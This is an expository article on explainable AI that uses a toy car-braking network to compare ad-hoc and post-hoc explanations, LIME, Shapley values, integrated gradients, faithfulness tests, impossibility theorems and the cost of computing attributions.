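# Explaining AI decisions as they are made and after: time limits and distributed representations

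## Explaining a decision while it is made and after it is made

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the study of how to show people why an AI system produced a particular output. MYCIN, a research program of the early 1970s for diagnosing bloodstream infections, used hand-written rules and could list the ones behind a given diagnosis. Neural networks, which many current systems use, learn their behaviour from data and have no such list, so researchers need another way to explain their outputs. A system produces an *ad-hoc* explanation while making a decision, and the explanation consists of the steps that make the decision. A *post-hoc* explanation comes afterwards, usually from a separate procedure run on the model.

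### What a neural network computes

A neural network is a long calculation carried out by units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the total through a simple function, commonly one that turns negative totals into zero. The result is the unit's activation. One run from input to output is called a forward pass. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time until the outputs on example data are close to the right ones. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, and only the activations change from one input to the next.

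Take a network that decides whether a car should brake. It is a made-up one, far smaller than anything on a road, and three numbers go into it:

- the radar return, from 0 to 1, for the strength of the echo from whatever is ahead;
- the camera detection, from 0 to 1, for how confident a separate vision program is that there is an obstacle in the lane;
- the closing speed, on a scale where 20 metres per second counts as 1.

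Suppose the radar return is 0.9, the camera detection is only 0.2, and the car is closing at 16 metres per second, which gives an input of 0.8. The network has two units in the middle, A and B, and every weight is 1. Unit A adds radar and camera and subtracts 0.5. Unit B adds radar and closing speed and subtracts 1. The car brakes if the sum of A and B is more than 1.

A = max(0, 0.9 + 0.2 − 0.5) = 0.6

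B = max(0, 0.9 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.7

A + B = 1.3, so the car brakes.

Even with the whole forward pass visible, it is not obvious why the car braked. Neither middle unit, A or B, represents anything with a name, and the radar return feeds into both. Rerunning the network with each input set to zero in turn helps explain the decision. Without the radar return, both middle units drop to zero and the car drives on. With the closing speed set to zero, the total is 0.6 and the car again drives on. Without the camera, the total is 1.1 and the car still brakes. So this stop depended on the radar return and the closing speed, and the camera didn't change the outcome. Finding this out took three more forward passes after the decision, on a network with two middle units. Large networks do the same kind of arithmetic with millions or billions of weights.

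### What counts as an explanation, and when it comes

Whether "the radar and the closing speed" is an explanation depends on who is asking. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) compares four definitions from earlier work on explainable systems and merges them into one. It defines an explanation as a piece of information that contributes to someone's understanding of a thing (the explanandum), in some context and for some goal. That person represents a target group and has its typical background knowledge. A passenger in the braking car may need only "something solid ahead, and we were closing fast". An engineer looking for a fault wants the values of A and B, and an accident investigator wants to know whether a better camera would have changed anything.

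One system can explain another. In the paper's running example, a smart-home app explains a coffee machine. The paper uses the term "self-explainable" only for a system that explains itself.

Towards the end of the paper, Leue and colleagues tighten the definition to require that the information be provably correct and measurably helpful. They think this is achievable because the systems they have in mind correspond to models "from the ground up", and one can deduce a correct explanation from such a model. A trained network has no such model apart from its own weights. Much of what researchers publish as explanations of neural networks would probably not meet the stricter definition. The looser definition is more useful because it lets us ask whether any given explanation is correct.

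Their timing rule compares the time of the explanation, t_E, with the time of the explanandum, t_X, which is the thing being explained. The explanation comes before the explanandum if t_E < t_X, during it if t_E = t_X, and after it if t_E > t_X. In the coffee example, Bob tries several times to order, gives up, and later gets a notification that the machine was still cleaning itself, so the explanation comes after. In a second example, a traffic system tells a passenger, Alice, about roadworks on her usual route, and her car then takes another one, so the explanation comes before.

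We can apply the rule only once we specify what is being explained, and a machine's decision usually offers several candidates. Alice's message came after the system had worked out that another route was faster, but before the car changed its route. The braking network finishes its forward pass in a small fraction of a second, while the stop takes seconds, so a voice that announces "obstacle ahead" half a second in comes after the computation and during the stop. *Explainability and the Fourth AI Revolution* (Michael, 2021) mentions cars that sound an alert just before they brake automatically, which is after the decision but before the action.

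When a person makes the final decision, an explanation can also be timed relative to that decision. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023), a report from CERRE, a European research centre on regulation, calls an explanation "ex-ante" if it reaches the person before they act on the algorithm's output. If a doctor reads why the software flagged a possible tumour and then makes the diagnosis, the explanation is ex-ante even though the software had already finished computing. This is the timing that matters to the patient, because the doctor can still disagree with the software.

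### Two questions in one pair of words

In practice, the distinction between ad-hoc and post-hoc explanations concerns what an explanation is made of as well as when it is produced. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (Calderon and Reichart, 2024), a survey of work on language-processing models, lists a property called "time", but it counts an explanation as *intrinsic* only if the system generates it during the prediction and the model relies on it. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), on software that analyses tissue slides, also mixes the two. It defines intrinsic methods as those whose explanation is part of the model's own computation, then describes the distinction as being about when the explanation appears.

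The two conditions can come apart, which leaves four combinations.

| | Made of the steps that produced the decision | Reconstructed by another procedure |
|---|---|---|
| **Comes with the decision** | A rule-based braking system displays the rule that fired as the brakes go on | A heat map of the camera image appears within milliseconds |
| **Comes later** | An investigator reads the logged rule path a year after the crash | An analyst fits a simpler model to the network's behaviour after the crash |

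A heat map colours the parts of an image by how much each one mattered to the output. It is one form of feature attribution, which gives every input a score for its contribution. If the car's computer could draw a heat map in five milliseconds, the driver could see it long before the car had stopped. That speed would not make the heat map more accurate, because it would still come from a second procedure with its own assumptions.

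A log written during a decision can explain it later. *XABPs* (Fettke, Fournier and colleagues, 2025), a paper on business workflows that run themselves, includes audit trails and rule execution logs among the explanations that suit auditors. An auditor may open such a log months after the decision, which makes the explanation post-hoc in timing. But if the system wrote each line as the rule fired, the log records the real steps, however late the auditor reads it.

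Michael describes a popular method of late reconstruction, which is to train a "twin" of the network, such as a decision tree, and use the tree to produce a reason whenever someone wants one. He objects that this reason does not describe how the network got its result, only a condition that the tree can express and that happens to hold in the data. A twin of the braking network might give the reason as "closing speed above 0.7" because every training example at those speeds also had a strong radar return. That rule would fit the examples but misdescribe the network, which does not brake at that speed when there is no radar return.

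Reconstructing an explanation is also often slow, which may be why "post-hoc" came to mean both late and reconstructed. Swamy, Frej and Käser (2023) write in *The future of human-centric eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) is not post-hoc explanations* that post-hoc methods often take tens of minutes to compute. Swamy (2025), in *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education*, reports that explanations for models of online courses often took ten minutes per student, in courses with hundreds or thousands of students. Both figures come from the same research group, which argues for replacing these methods, and they show only that lateness and reconstruction tend to go together in that kind of work.

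The remaining explanations are prompt and also made of the real steps. Swamy and colleagues propose a network in which a first stage picks a small set of input features and passes only those to the rest of the network. The list of chosen features comes out with the prediction, and it has to be right because the later stages received nothing else. But the list doesn't explain why the first stage chose those features or what the later stages did with them. Calderon and Reichart acknowledge the same limit in the methods they call intrinsic, where an opaque network often extracts the readable features that a transparent final step then uses. The braking car would have this problem even with hand-written rules, because the rules would start from a camera detection of 0.2, which comes from a vision program whose steps nobody has explained.

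Some authors keep the two questions apart. Michael discusses "post-hoc vs by design" and "real-time vs delayed" under separate headings. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) keeps the term "post-hoc" but sorts explanations by their source rather than by when they are given. *Introspective* explanations come from the system's own decision process. *Post-hoc rationalisations* come from another system or module, or from one that watches the decisions from outside and knows no more than any other observer.

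### The rival words

Authors use "ad-hoc" less often than "intrinsic", "in-hoc" or "run-time", and they use all of these terms inconsistently. "Post-hoc" also has two meanings. The thesis *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) uses it to mean after the model has made its decision, while two surveys from the same year, *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) and *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), use it to mean after training. For example, an engineer might chart how the finished braking network responds to closing speed a week before the car goes on sale. The chart is a post-hoc explanation by the surveys' definition, but by the timing rule of Leue and colleagues, it comes before any stop it might help to explain.

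| Term | Meanings in use |
|---|---|
| Ante-hoc | Given before the event (Leue and colleagues); supplied by a model that is transparent by design (*Human-aligned Deep Learning*) |
| Intrinsic | Generated during the prediction and relied on by the model (Calderon and Reichart); another word for ante-hoc (*A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*) |
| In-hoc | Taken from the model's internals as it runs, or made available by special training (Swamy and colleagues) |
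| Run-time | Delivered while the process is running (Fettke and colleagues) |
| Ex-ante | Before the system acts or decides (Fettke and colleagues); before the human decides (CERRE) |
| Ex-post | After the decision, for someone who wants to challenge it (CERRE) |

These definitions are loose enough that the same method can be classified differently. Swamy and colleagues class Grad-CAM, which works back from a network's output to highlight the regions of an image that mattered, as in-hoc, while the pathology taxonomy classes it as post hoc. Attention weights, the numbers that set how strongly some networks draw on each part of the input, are intrinsic in the pathology taxonomy, but Calderon and Reichart group them with post-hoc methods. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* also separates models that are simple enough to interpret as they stand from "ante-hoc" models, which had to be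 redesigned to be interpretable. *GFGE* (2026), which proposes a common framework for all these methods, accepts that hybrids can have several valid labels. Since a label therefore gives little information about a method, it is safer to ask when the explanation reached somebody and what it was made from.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

What an explanation is made from affects its faithfulness, the degree to which it reports what actually produced the decision. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation sounds to the person who gets it. "The car braked because the camera saw an obstacle" is a plausible account of the stop above, and most passengers would accept it. But it is unfaithful, because the camera hardly registered anything and the car would have braked without it.

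Michael describes a self-driving car that swerves and narrowly misses a cyclist. The passengers assume that it swerved to avoid him, but the car then explains that it swerved to mark its birthday, having left the factory exactly a year earlier. The passengers' explanation was plausible, and believing it would have led them to trust a car that nobody should trust. Calderon and Reichart warn that unfaithful explanations are especially dangerous when they seem plausible, because people use them to make decisions. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* lists tasks that require knowing which kind of explanation one has. These include predicting how a critical system will behave and correcting faults, where a false explanation could lead an engineer to spend a week on the wrong sensor.

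The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued that an explanation completely faithful to what a model computes would be equal to the model, so any separate explanation must be wrong somewhere. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) quotes her in setting out the case it argues against. Her argument seems right about a second model that is supposed to stand in for the network everywhere, but too strong for smaller claims, which can leave out a great deal without being wrong. For example, "Without the radar return the car would not have braked" is entirely true of the little network without being a copy of it.

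*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls for researchers to distinguish between the different virtues of an explanation. It also proposes treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because an all-or-nothing standard may be unrealistic.

Complete faithfulness is also not enough. The three lines of arithmetic that gave 1.3 record exactly why the car braked, but they explain nothing to a passenger, and by Leue and colleagues' definition they are not an explanation for that passenger.

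## How explanations are computed after a decision

Most post-hoc methods explain a decision with feature attributions, one score per input, instead of the arithmetic of the forward pass. To compute the scores, a program reruns the network on altered inputs or measures how the output responds to small changes in the inputs. Setting the radar, the camera and the closing speed to zero one at a time was a crude version of this.

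Suppose a second car has a larger network with the same three inputs: radar (R), camera (C) and closing speed (S). The network outputs a braking score between 0 and 1, and during one stop the score was 0.9. Afterwards, an engineer reruns the network with some of the readings withheld. In the table, v is the output when only the listed readings are available.

| Readings available | v |
|---|---|
| none | 0.1 |
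| R | 0.3 |
| C | 0.2 |
| S | 0.1 |
| R and C | 0.6 |
| R and S | 0.5 |
| C and S | 0.3 |
| R, C and S | 0.9 |

A network can't run with a reading missing, so "withheld" here means that the engineer replaced the reading with readings from other drives and averaged the outputs.

### LIME

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?* It fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around one input, in five steps:

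1. Describe the input by parts that a person would recognise, each of which can be on or off. In a text these are words, and in a picture they are patches of similar pixels.
2. Switch off some of the parts at random, many times over, to get a set of altered inputs.
3. Run the network on each altered input z and record the output f(z).
4. Weight each altered input by its closeness to the original, π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the two and σ sets how fast the weight falls off.
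5. Fit a linear model g, which gives each part a fixed score and adds up the scores of the parts that are on. The best g is the one that makes Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² as small as possible.

For texts and pictures, there is also a limit on how many parts can have a score, so that the list stays short enough to read.

With three readings there are only eight combinations, so the engineer can use the whole table and skip the random sampling. Say the weight falls to a third with each reading withheld. The best fit is then

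g = −0.18 + 0.50 R + 0.325 C + 0.225 S

where each letter is 1 if the reading is available and 0 if not. This answers the question "which parts of the input matter most near this case, if we treat the network as a straight line?" The radar comes first. With all three readings the line gives 0.87, where the network gave 0.9, and with none it gives −0.18, which isn't even a possible braking score. LIME tolerates that second error because the case is far from the original and has little weight.

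The scores also depend on σ, which has no single correct value. If the weight halved with each withheld reading, the scores would be 0.47, 0.30 and 0.20. When there are too many parts to try every combination, random sampling adds more variation. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) describes several such sources of uncertainty in LIME and warns against overlooking them. Ribeiro and colleagues themselves point out two other limits. A network's output may curve so sharply near the input that no straight line fits it. The chosen parts may also be unsuited to explaining the decision. If a model labels sepia photographs "retro", no list of patches can explain why, because the colour is everywhere.

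### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it is a way to divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the readings are the players, and the payoff is the rise in the braking score from 0.1 to 0.9. The engineer adds the readings one at a time, notes how much each one raises the output, and averages over every possible order. For reading i, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |T|! × (n − |T| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(T with i) − v(T) ]

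The sum runs over every set T of readings that doesn't include i, |T| is the number of readings in T, and n is the number of inputs. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the readings in T come before i.

The first row below shows the steps for the order R, C, S. The radar raises the output from 0.1 to 0.3, the camera raises it to 0.6, and the closing speed raises it to 0.9.

| Order | R adds | C adds | S adds |
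|---|---|---|---|
| R, C, S | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| R, S, C | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| C, R, S | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| C, S, R | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| S, R, C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| S, C, R | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

The averages add up to 0.8, which is exactly the rise from 0.1 to 0.9. So an input's Shapley value is how much of the difference between this output and the usual output we credit to that input.

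*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) brought this method and several others, including LIME, into one framework called SHAP. It shows that only Shapley values satisfy three conditions together. The scores must add up to the output, an absent input must score zero, and an input's score must not fall when the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before in every combination. LIME's usual settings break at least one of these conditions, as in the 0.87 example above. However, Lundberg and Lee found that LIME's fitting procedure gives Shapley values if the weights are right. For three inputs, the right weights treat the six mixed combinations equally and force the line through the two ends, 0.1 and 0.9. Their sampling version of this procedure, Kernel SHAP, is useful because the number of combinations doubles with every extra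 input.

In SHAP's definition, the values substituted for withheld readings should be plausible alongside the known readings. Programs commonly treat the inputs as independent and draw these values from other examples, regardless of the known readings. This can pair the radar echo of a lorry ten metres ahead with the camera reading of an empty road, a combination that may never have appeared in the network's training data.

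### What the scores leave out

The radar alone raises the braking score by 0.2, and the camera alone raises it by 0.1. Together they raise it by 0.5, so 0.2 of the rise appears only when both are present. A careful designer might want the two to reinforce each other this way, since either sensor alone could be wrong. The Shapley values split this extra 0.2 equally between the radar and the camera, and treat the other pairs the same way, so the interactions can't be seen in the values. The closing speed adds nothing by itself, so its Shapley value of 0.15 comes entirely from its effect when combined with other inputs.

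A second network could have the same Shapley values even if its inputs didn't reinforce one another. Its output starts at 0.1 and always rises by 0.40 for the radar, 0.25 for the camera and 0.15 for the speed. If fog blinds the camera, this network outputs 0.65, while the first outputs 0.5. An engineer can't tell from the Shapley values which car will still brake in fog, but could have told from one row of the original table.

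The scores also don't show how the network combined the readings. They are computed only from outputs, so two networks with the same eight outputs get the same scores, even if one checks the radar against the camera and the other reaches its total by some accident of training. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) require this, arguing that credit for an output should not depend on how the function is built. That is reasonable for dividing credit, but it means the scores can't show anything about the network's steps. They say in their conclusion that they have not addressed interactions between inputs or the network's logic.

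### Integrated gradients

The integrated gradients method uses the gradient of the output with respect to each input, which is the rate at which the output changes when that input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Gradients are easy to get from a neural network because training uses them too. But an input can matter even where its gradient is zero, because the output can level off. For example, f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, which would suggest that x doesn't matter, even though the output would be 0 if x were 0.

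Sundararajan and colleagues avoid this by collecting gradients along a route. They choose a baseline input x′ that stands for "nothing there", such as a black image, and move in a straight line from it to the real input x. The score for input i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where F is the network and α is how far along the line we are, from 0 to 1. In words, it is the distance the input travelled multiplied by the average gradient on the way. A computer replaces the integral with a sum over points on the line, and 20 to 300 points are usually enough.

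The scores for the two-unit network in the first example can be worked out by hand. All three inputs start at zero and rise together to 0.9 for the radar, 0.2 for the camera and 0.8 for the closing speed. Unit A stays at zero until 45% of the way along, and unit B until 59%. The camera feeds only A, so its gradient is 1 for the last 55% of the way, and its score is 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.11. The closing speed feeds only B, which is on for the last 41%, so its score is 0.8 × 0.41 = 0.33. The radar feeds both, so its score is 0.9 × (0.55 + 0.41) = 0.86. The scores add up to 1.30, the network's output.

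The method therefore measures how much each input contributes to the change in output as the inputs move from the baseline to their actual values. Shapley values for the same stop, with zeros in place of withheld readings, are 0.85 for the radar, 0.10 for the camera and 0.35 for the speed. The two methods give similar results here, but they can differ more. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zeros. Integrated gradients credit the whole output to the first input, because it stays the smaller of the two all the way from the baseline, while Shapley values credit half to each input. The researchers call the choice between these results "somewhat subjective".

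They also prove that the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of the mathematics, accepts such results but notes that each fixes the type of method and the path in advance. The baseline is another choice, and it has odd effects. If the baseline is a black image, every black pixel in the real image matches it and scores exactly zero, even if the network relied on that pixel to read a road sign.

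### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input, ideally a small one, that would have changed the decision. Two examples for the two-unit network are "if the closing speed had been 10 metres per second instead of 16, the car would not have braked" and "if the radar return had been 0.75 instead of 0.9, the car would not have braked". Changing the camera input alone would not have prevented braking, since the car brakes even with the camera at zero. People usually want a counterfactual when they hope to get a different decision next time. For example, a refused loan applicant would like to know whether a higher credit score would help. Researchers call the search for such changes algorithmic recourse. Anyone can check a counterfactual by running the model on the changed input. But there are usually many counterfactuals for a decision, and each one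 describes a single alternative and doesn't show how the network got from input to output.

### Tests of faithfulness

It is hard to test whether a heat map is faithful, because nobody has the correct map to compare it with. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) instead tested whether maps change when a network's learning is erased, as they should if they show what the network has learned. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, a network trained to recognise objects in photographs, with random numbers, starting at the layer nearest the output and working down. At each stage they redrew the maps and measured how similar they were to the originals. They also ran the test on two smaller networks.

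Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed as the network was randomized. Guided backpropagation, which works back through the network and discards negative signals on the way, produced almost the same map however much of the network was random, and so did a version of Grad-CAM combined with it. These maps looked a lot like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes and has no training. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The pattern of positive and negative scores lost all correlation with the original almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but someone looking at the map would have noticed little change because the bird in the photograph was still visible after several rounds of randomizing.

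In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, the part of the image a person would expect it to highlight.

A reply, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), shows that the test's result depends on the images used. When an image contains several objects and only one determines the label, guided backpropagation highlights the right object for a trained network but not for a random one, so it passes. An image with a single object seems to give a map little else to highlight. The original test is still a fair warning about judging maps by eye, but failing it doesn't prove a method useless in every case, and passing it shows only that the map depends on the weights in some way.

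*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) challenges the methods with the strongest mathematical justification. Its theorem covers every method that is "complete" and "linear", including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between this output and the average output over the baseline. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input gets the score it would get alone.

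Suppose a user wants to know whether the output would rise or fall if one input went up slightly. The theorem says that, over a rich enough class of models,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Here sensitivity is the user's chance of recognizing a falling output, and specificity is the chance of recognizing a rising one. Both are worst-case values across the models. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, and no rule based on the scores can beat that trade-off.

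The reason is easiest to see with a single input. Completeness requires its score to equal the output minus the average output over the baseline. If a network takes only the closing speed, outputs 0.9 at 16 metres per second and averages 0.5 over the baseline, the score is 0.4 whether the output is rising or falling with speed at that point. With more inputs, the proof constructs a model with any chosen local behaviour and any chosen score by changing the model far from the input being explained, in a region the baseline still covers. Ordinary neural networks are flexible enough to represent such models.

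Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether real training produces these awkward models, using eight standard datasets. For each dataset, they trained ten networks from different random starts, drew 20 examples, and compared predictions based on the scores with what the network did when they varied the input directly. The predictions were whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing on both. Plain gradients and LIME, which the theorem doesn't cover, could do better on simple tables of data, but on images every method was about as good as guessing.

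Shapley values can still be correct as accounts of credit, but people err when they use them to answer a different question. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain rules for admitting patients had no effect on the outcome, but near-zero values don't establish that. They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times to find out, as the engineer did to learn about fog.

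### Disagreement and instability

Explanation methods that measure different things sometimes give different weights to the same inputs. For the two-unit network, the plain gradient is 2 for the radar and 1 each for the camera and the speed, while integrated gradients attribute three times as much to the speed as to the camera. Both results are correct by their own definitions, but an engineer with a faulty car still has to decide which sensor to check first.

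In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) examined how often explanations of the same decision disagree. They interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work, and 21 had run into such disagreements. One described a loan refusal where a past bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another. The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. On data about criminal defendants, with seven facts per person, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the facts in partly opposite orders for a number of defendants. On news articles, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. On images, LIME and Kernel SHAP, working on patches, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while the correlation across pixels was 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which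 averages gradients over noisy copies of the image.

A separate group of about 25 people then looked at pairs of conflicting explanations and chose which to rely on. In 86% of responses, they used a rule of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to choose. This suggests that many users don't know which question their favourite method answers. That is more worrying than the disagreement itself, since methods that answer different questions can give different results and still all be useful.

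Two explanation methods can agree and still miss the same thing. For example, any two that only add up scores would miss the link between radar and camera. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train networks so that different explainers agree about them, but that agreement wouldn't show that the explanations are right. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) claims a computer-checked proof that no ranking of inputs can be faithful, stable and complete all at once when the inputs are correlated, as they are for a radar and a camera pointed at the same road. The argument starts from the fact that equally good models can rely on correlated inputs to different degrees.

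Even a single method can produce different explanations for reasons that have little to do with the decision. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) trained a model on 1994 US census records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000, and then froze it. He grouped people's ages into three, five or ten bands before passing them to the model, drawing the bands in two ways. In the coarsest version, the model received an age of 29 for everyone under about 41. He explained the same 120 predictions each time. He also reran each explainer on unchanged data with different random seeds, to measure how much the scores varied with the seed alone.

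Kernel SHAP's score for age changed by 2.4 to 59 times as much as this random variation across the six conditions. LIME's score changed by more than the random variation in only two of them. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of people, but between 45% and 94% of people had a large change in their SHAP score for age while their predicted class stayed the same. The inputs' order of importance hardly changed, and the top three typically stayed the same. A reader could therefore usually rely on a shortlist of the most important inputs, but the score for age depended on a routine step in data preparation.

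LIME is not necessarily more robust than Kernel SHAP. Patel found that LIME's scores were about five times noisier relative to their size, and this noise may hide a real effect. Some of the change in the SHAP scores is also legitimate, because the model received a different age. The study covers one dataset, one input and one type of model, and it measures whether scores are stable, not whether they are correct.

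### The defence of approximate explanations

People use post-hoc methods anyway, and some researchers think they are right to. In *Position*, a 2024 workshop paper, Oh defends these methods for scientific research against critics such as Rudin, who would prefer models that people can read directly. Oh argues that human experts also explain themselves after the fact. Studies have found that what experts attend to often differs from the reasons they report, but we trust them because they have a good record. Scientists likewise learn from models they know to be simplified. Oh calls the standard he wants "bounded factivity", meaning truth within limits that the user has stated. An explanation suggests a hypothesis about the world, which an experiment then tests.

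The comparison with experts is weaker than it looks, because a doctor's record of correct diagnoses is a reason to trust her diagnoses but not her account of how she reached them. Similarly, a network's accuracy is not a reason to trust its heat maps. Oh also excludes methods that do no better than random attribution, citing Bilodeau and colleagues for examples. For questions about how a model behaves near a given input, this would rule out SHAP and integrated gradients, two of the most popular methods.

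The argument about simplified models is better. An approximation can be informative if we know roughly how wrong it is, and we can measure that for some of these methods. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing users how well LIME's straight line fits the samples. In Patel's experiment, the line typically accounted for a little over half of the variation in the model's output, which is worth knowing before relying on a score. However, the fit hardly changed when the scores did, so a good fit doesn't guarantee a stable explanation.

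The most convincing cases are ones where researchers used an explanation as a lead and then checked it. Ribeiro and colleagues had a program that sorted online posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME's explanation of one decision listed words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either topic. In the training data, "Posting" appeared in 22% of the examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The program had learned from the message headers. Sundararajan and colleagues noticed that a chemistry network gave identical scores to atoms with different neighbours, and traced this to a flaw in the network's design. In both cases the explanation only had to be good enough to show the researchers where to look, because the conclusive evidence came from the data and the design. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* similarly treats explanations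 as one signal to use alongside other ways of testing a model. The researchers also had as long as they needed to check, since no decision depended on the result.

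## How long an explanation takes to compute

Rerunning the model takes up most of a post-hoc method's time, so one way to compare these methods is to count the runs. To get exact Shapley values for three readings, the engineer needed the braking network's output for every combination of them, which is 2³ = 8 runs. For n inputs, the number is 2ⁿ. The table assumes that each run takes 5 milliseconds and the runs happen one after another.

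| Inputs | Runs | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 0.04 seconds |
| 10 | 1,024 | 5 seconds |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 87 minutes |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | 62 days |

In practice, an explanation usually takes more runs, because withheld readings need substitutes. If the engineer draws the substitutes from 100 other drives, almost every combination takes 100 runs. A graphics processor can do many runs at once, which shortens the wait, but each extra input still doubles the work.

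Setting each input to zero in turn takes one run of the network per input. Integrated gradients usually need at most a few hundred gradient calculations, however many inputs there are. A plain gradient needs one forward and one backward pass through the network.

### What the hardness results prove

Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026), in *Verified SHAP*, name decision trees and additive models as two kinds of model whose exact Shapley values are quick to compute. In an additive model, an input contributes the same amount whatever other inputs are available, so one comparison per input is enough. The second network in the fog example was additive, so four runs would have given its Shapley values. An additive model with twenty inputs would need 21 runs instead of a million.

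For neural networks in general, computing exact Shapley values is "#P-hard", a result that Boetius and colleagues credit to *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2020). #P (pronounced "sharp P") is a class of problems that involve counting solutions, such as the number of seating plans that keep every pair of enemies apart. Deciding whether any such plan exists is a problem in the better-known class NP. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in #P, so a method that quickly found exact Shapley values for every neural network could also be used to count seating plans quickly. Few researchers expect such a method to exist.

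This result is about the worst case. If the usual assumptions hold, no fast method works for every network, but a particular network may be nearly additive and therefore easy. Boetius and colleagues note that the theorem doesn't settle whether exact values are sometimes quick to compute in practice.

The theorem is also about exact values, and an approximate value can take much less time to compute. A Shapley value is an average over orders, so we can estimate it from a sample. Across the six orders for the braking network, the radar added between 0.2 and 0.6. If a program draws m orders at random and averages the radar's contributions, the typical error is about 0.16/√m, which is 0.016 for 100 orders. The error depends on the spread of the contributions, not on the number of inputs. With twenty inputs and a similar spread, 100 orders take about 2,000 runs, or 10 seconds instead of 87 minutes.

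Halving the sampling error, however, takes four times as many orders. An error of 0.016 hardly matters for the radar, but it could reverse the sign of a score near zero. *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (2021) also includes proofs that in some cases even a good approximation is hard to compute.

### Training one network to explain another

Ten seconds is still too slow for a car that is about to brake. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, moved most of the work to before the decision. They train a second network, the explainer, which takes the same input as the model and outputs all the Shapley values in one forward pass. Researchers call this an amortized explainer, because it spreads the cost of training over all the explanations it later produces. Each training step goes as follows:

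1. Take an example x from the training data and pick a random set T of its inputs, using the same weights as Kernel SHAP.
2. Run the model with only the inputs in T available, which gives v(T).
3. Run the explainer on x to get a score φᵢ for every input, and add up the scores of the inputs in T.
4. Adjust the explainer's weights to bring this sum closer to the rise in the model's output, v(T) − v(none).

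The quantity that training reduces is the average, over many examples and sets, of

[ v(T) − v(none) − Σ φᵢ(x) ]²

where the sum runs over the inputs in T. This is the same least-squares problem that Kernel SHAP solves, but Kernel SHAP starts again for every decision, while FastSHAP looks for one function that solves it for all of them.

Suppose T is the radar and the camera, which together raise the braking score by 0.5. If the explainer gives them scores of 0.40 and 0.25, the sum is 0.65 and the squared difference is 0.0225. Those scores are the correct Shapley values, but some error remains because the two sensors reinforce each other. Over all the combinations, the Shapley values still give the smallest total error of any scores that add up to the full rise of 0.8. The explainer can therefore learn them without being trained on correct examples, which is useful because correct values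 take a long time to compute.

The scores have to add up to the full rise for this to work. One way to ensure that is to divide any shortfall equally among the scores. If the explainer's three scores add up to 0.74 instead of 0.80, each goes up by 0.02.

Jethani and colleagues tested FastSHAP on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. They divided each picture into 196 patches and timed several methods on 1,000 pictures, using one graphics processor. Kernel SHAP took 453.69 minutes and FastSHAP took 0.04 minutes, after 693.57 minutes of training. Per picture, that comes to:

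| Method | Time per picture | Training beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP | 2.4 milliseconds | 11.6 hours |
| Grad-CAM | 23 milliseconds | none |
| Integrated gradients | 55 milliseconds | none |
| Kernel SHAP | 27 seconds | none |

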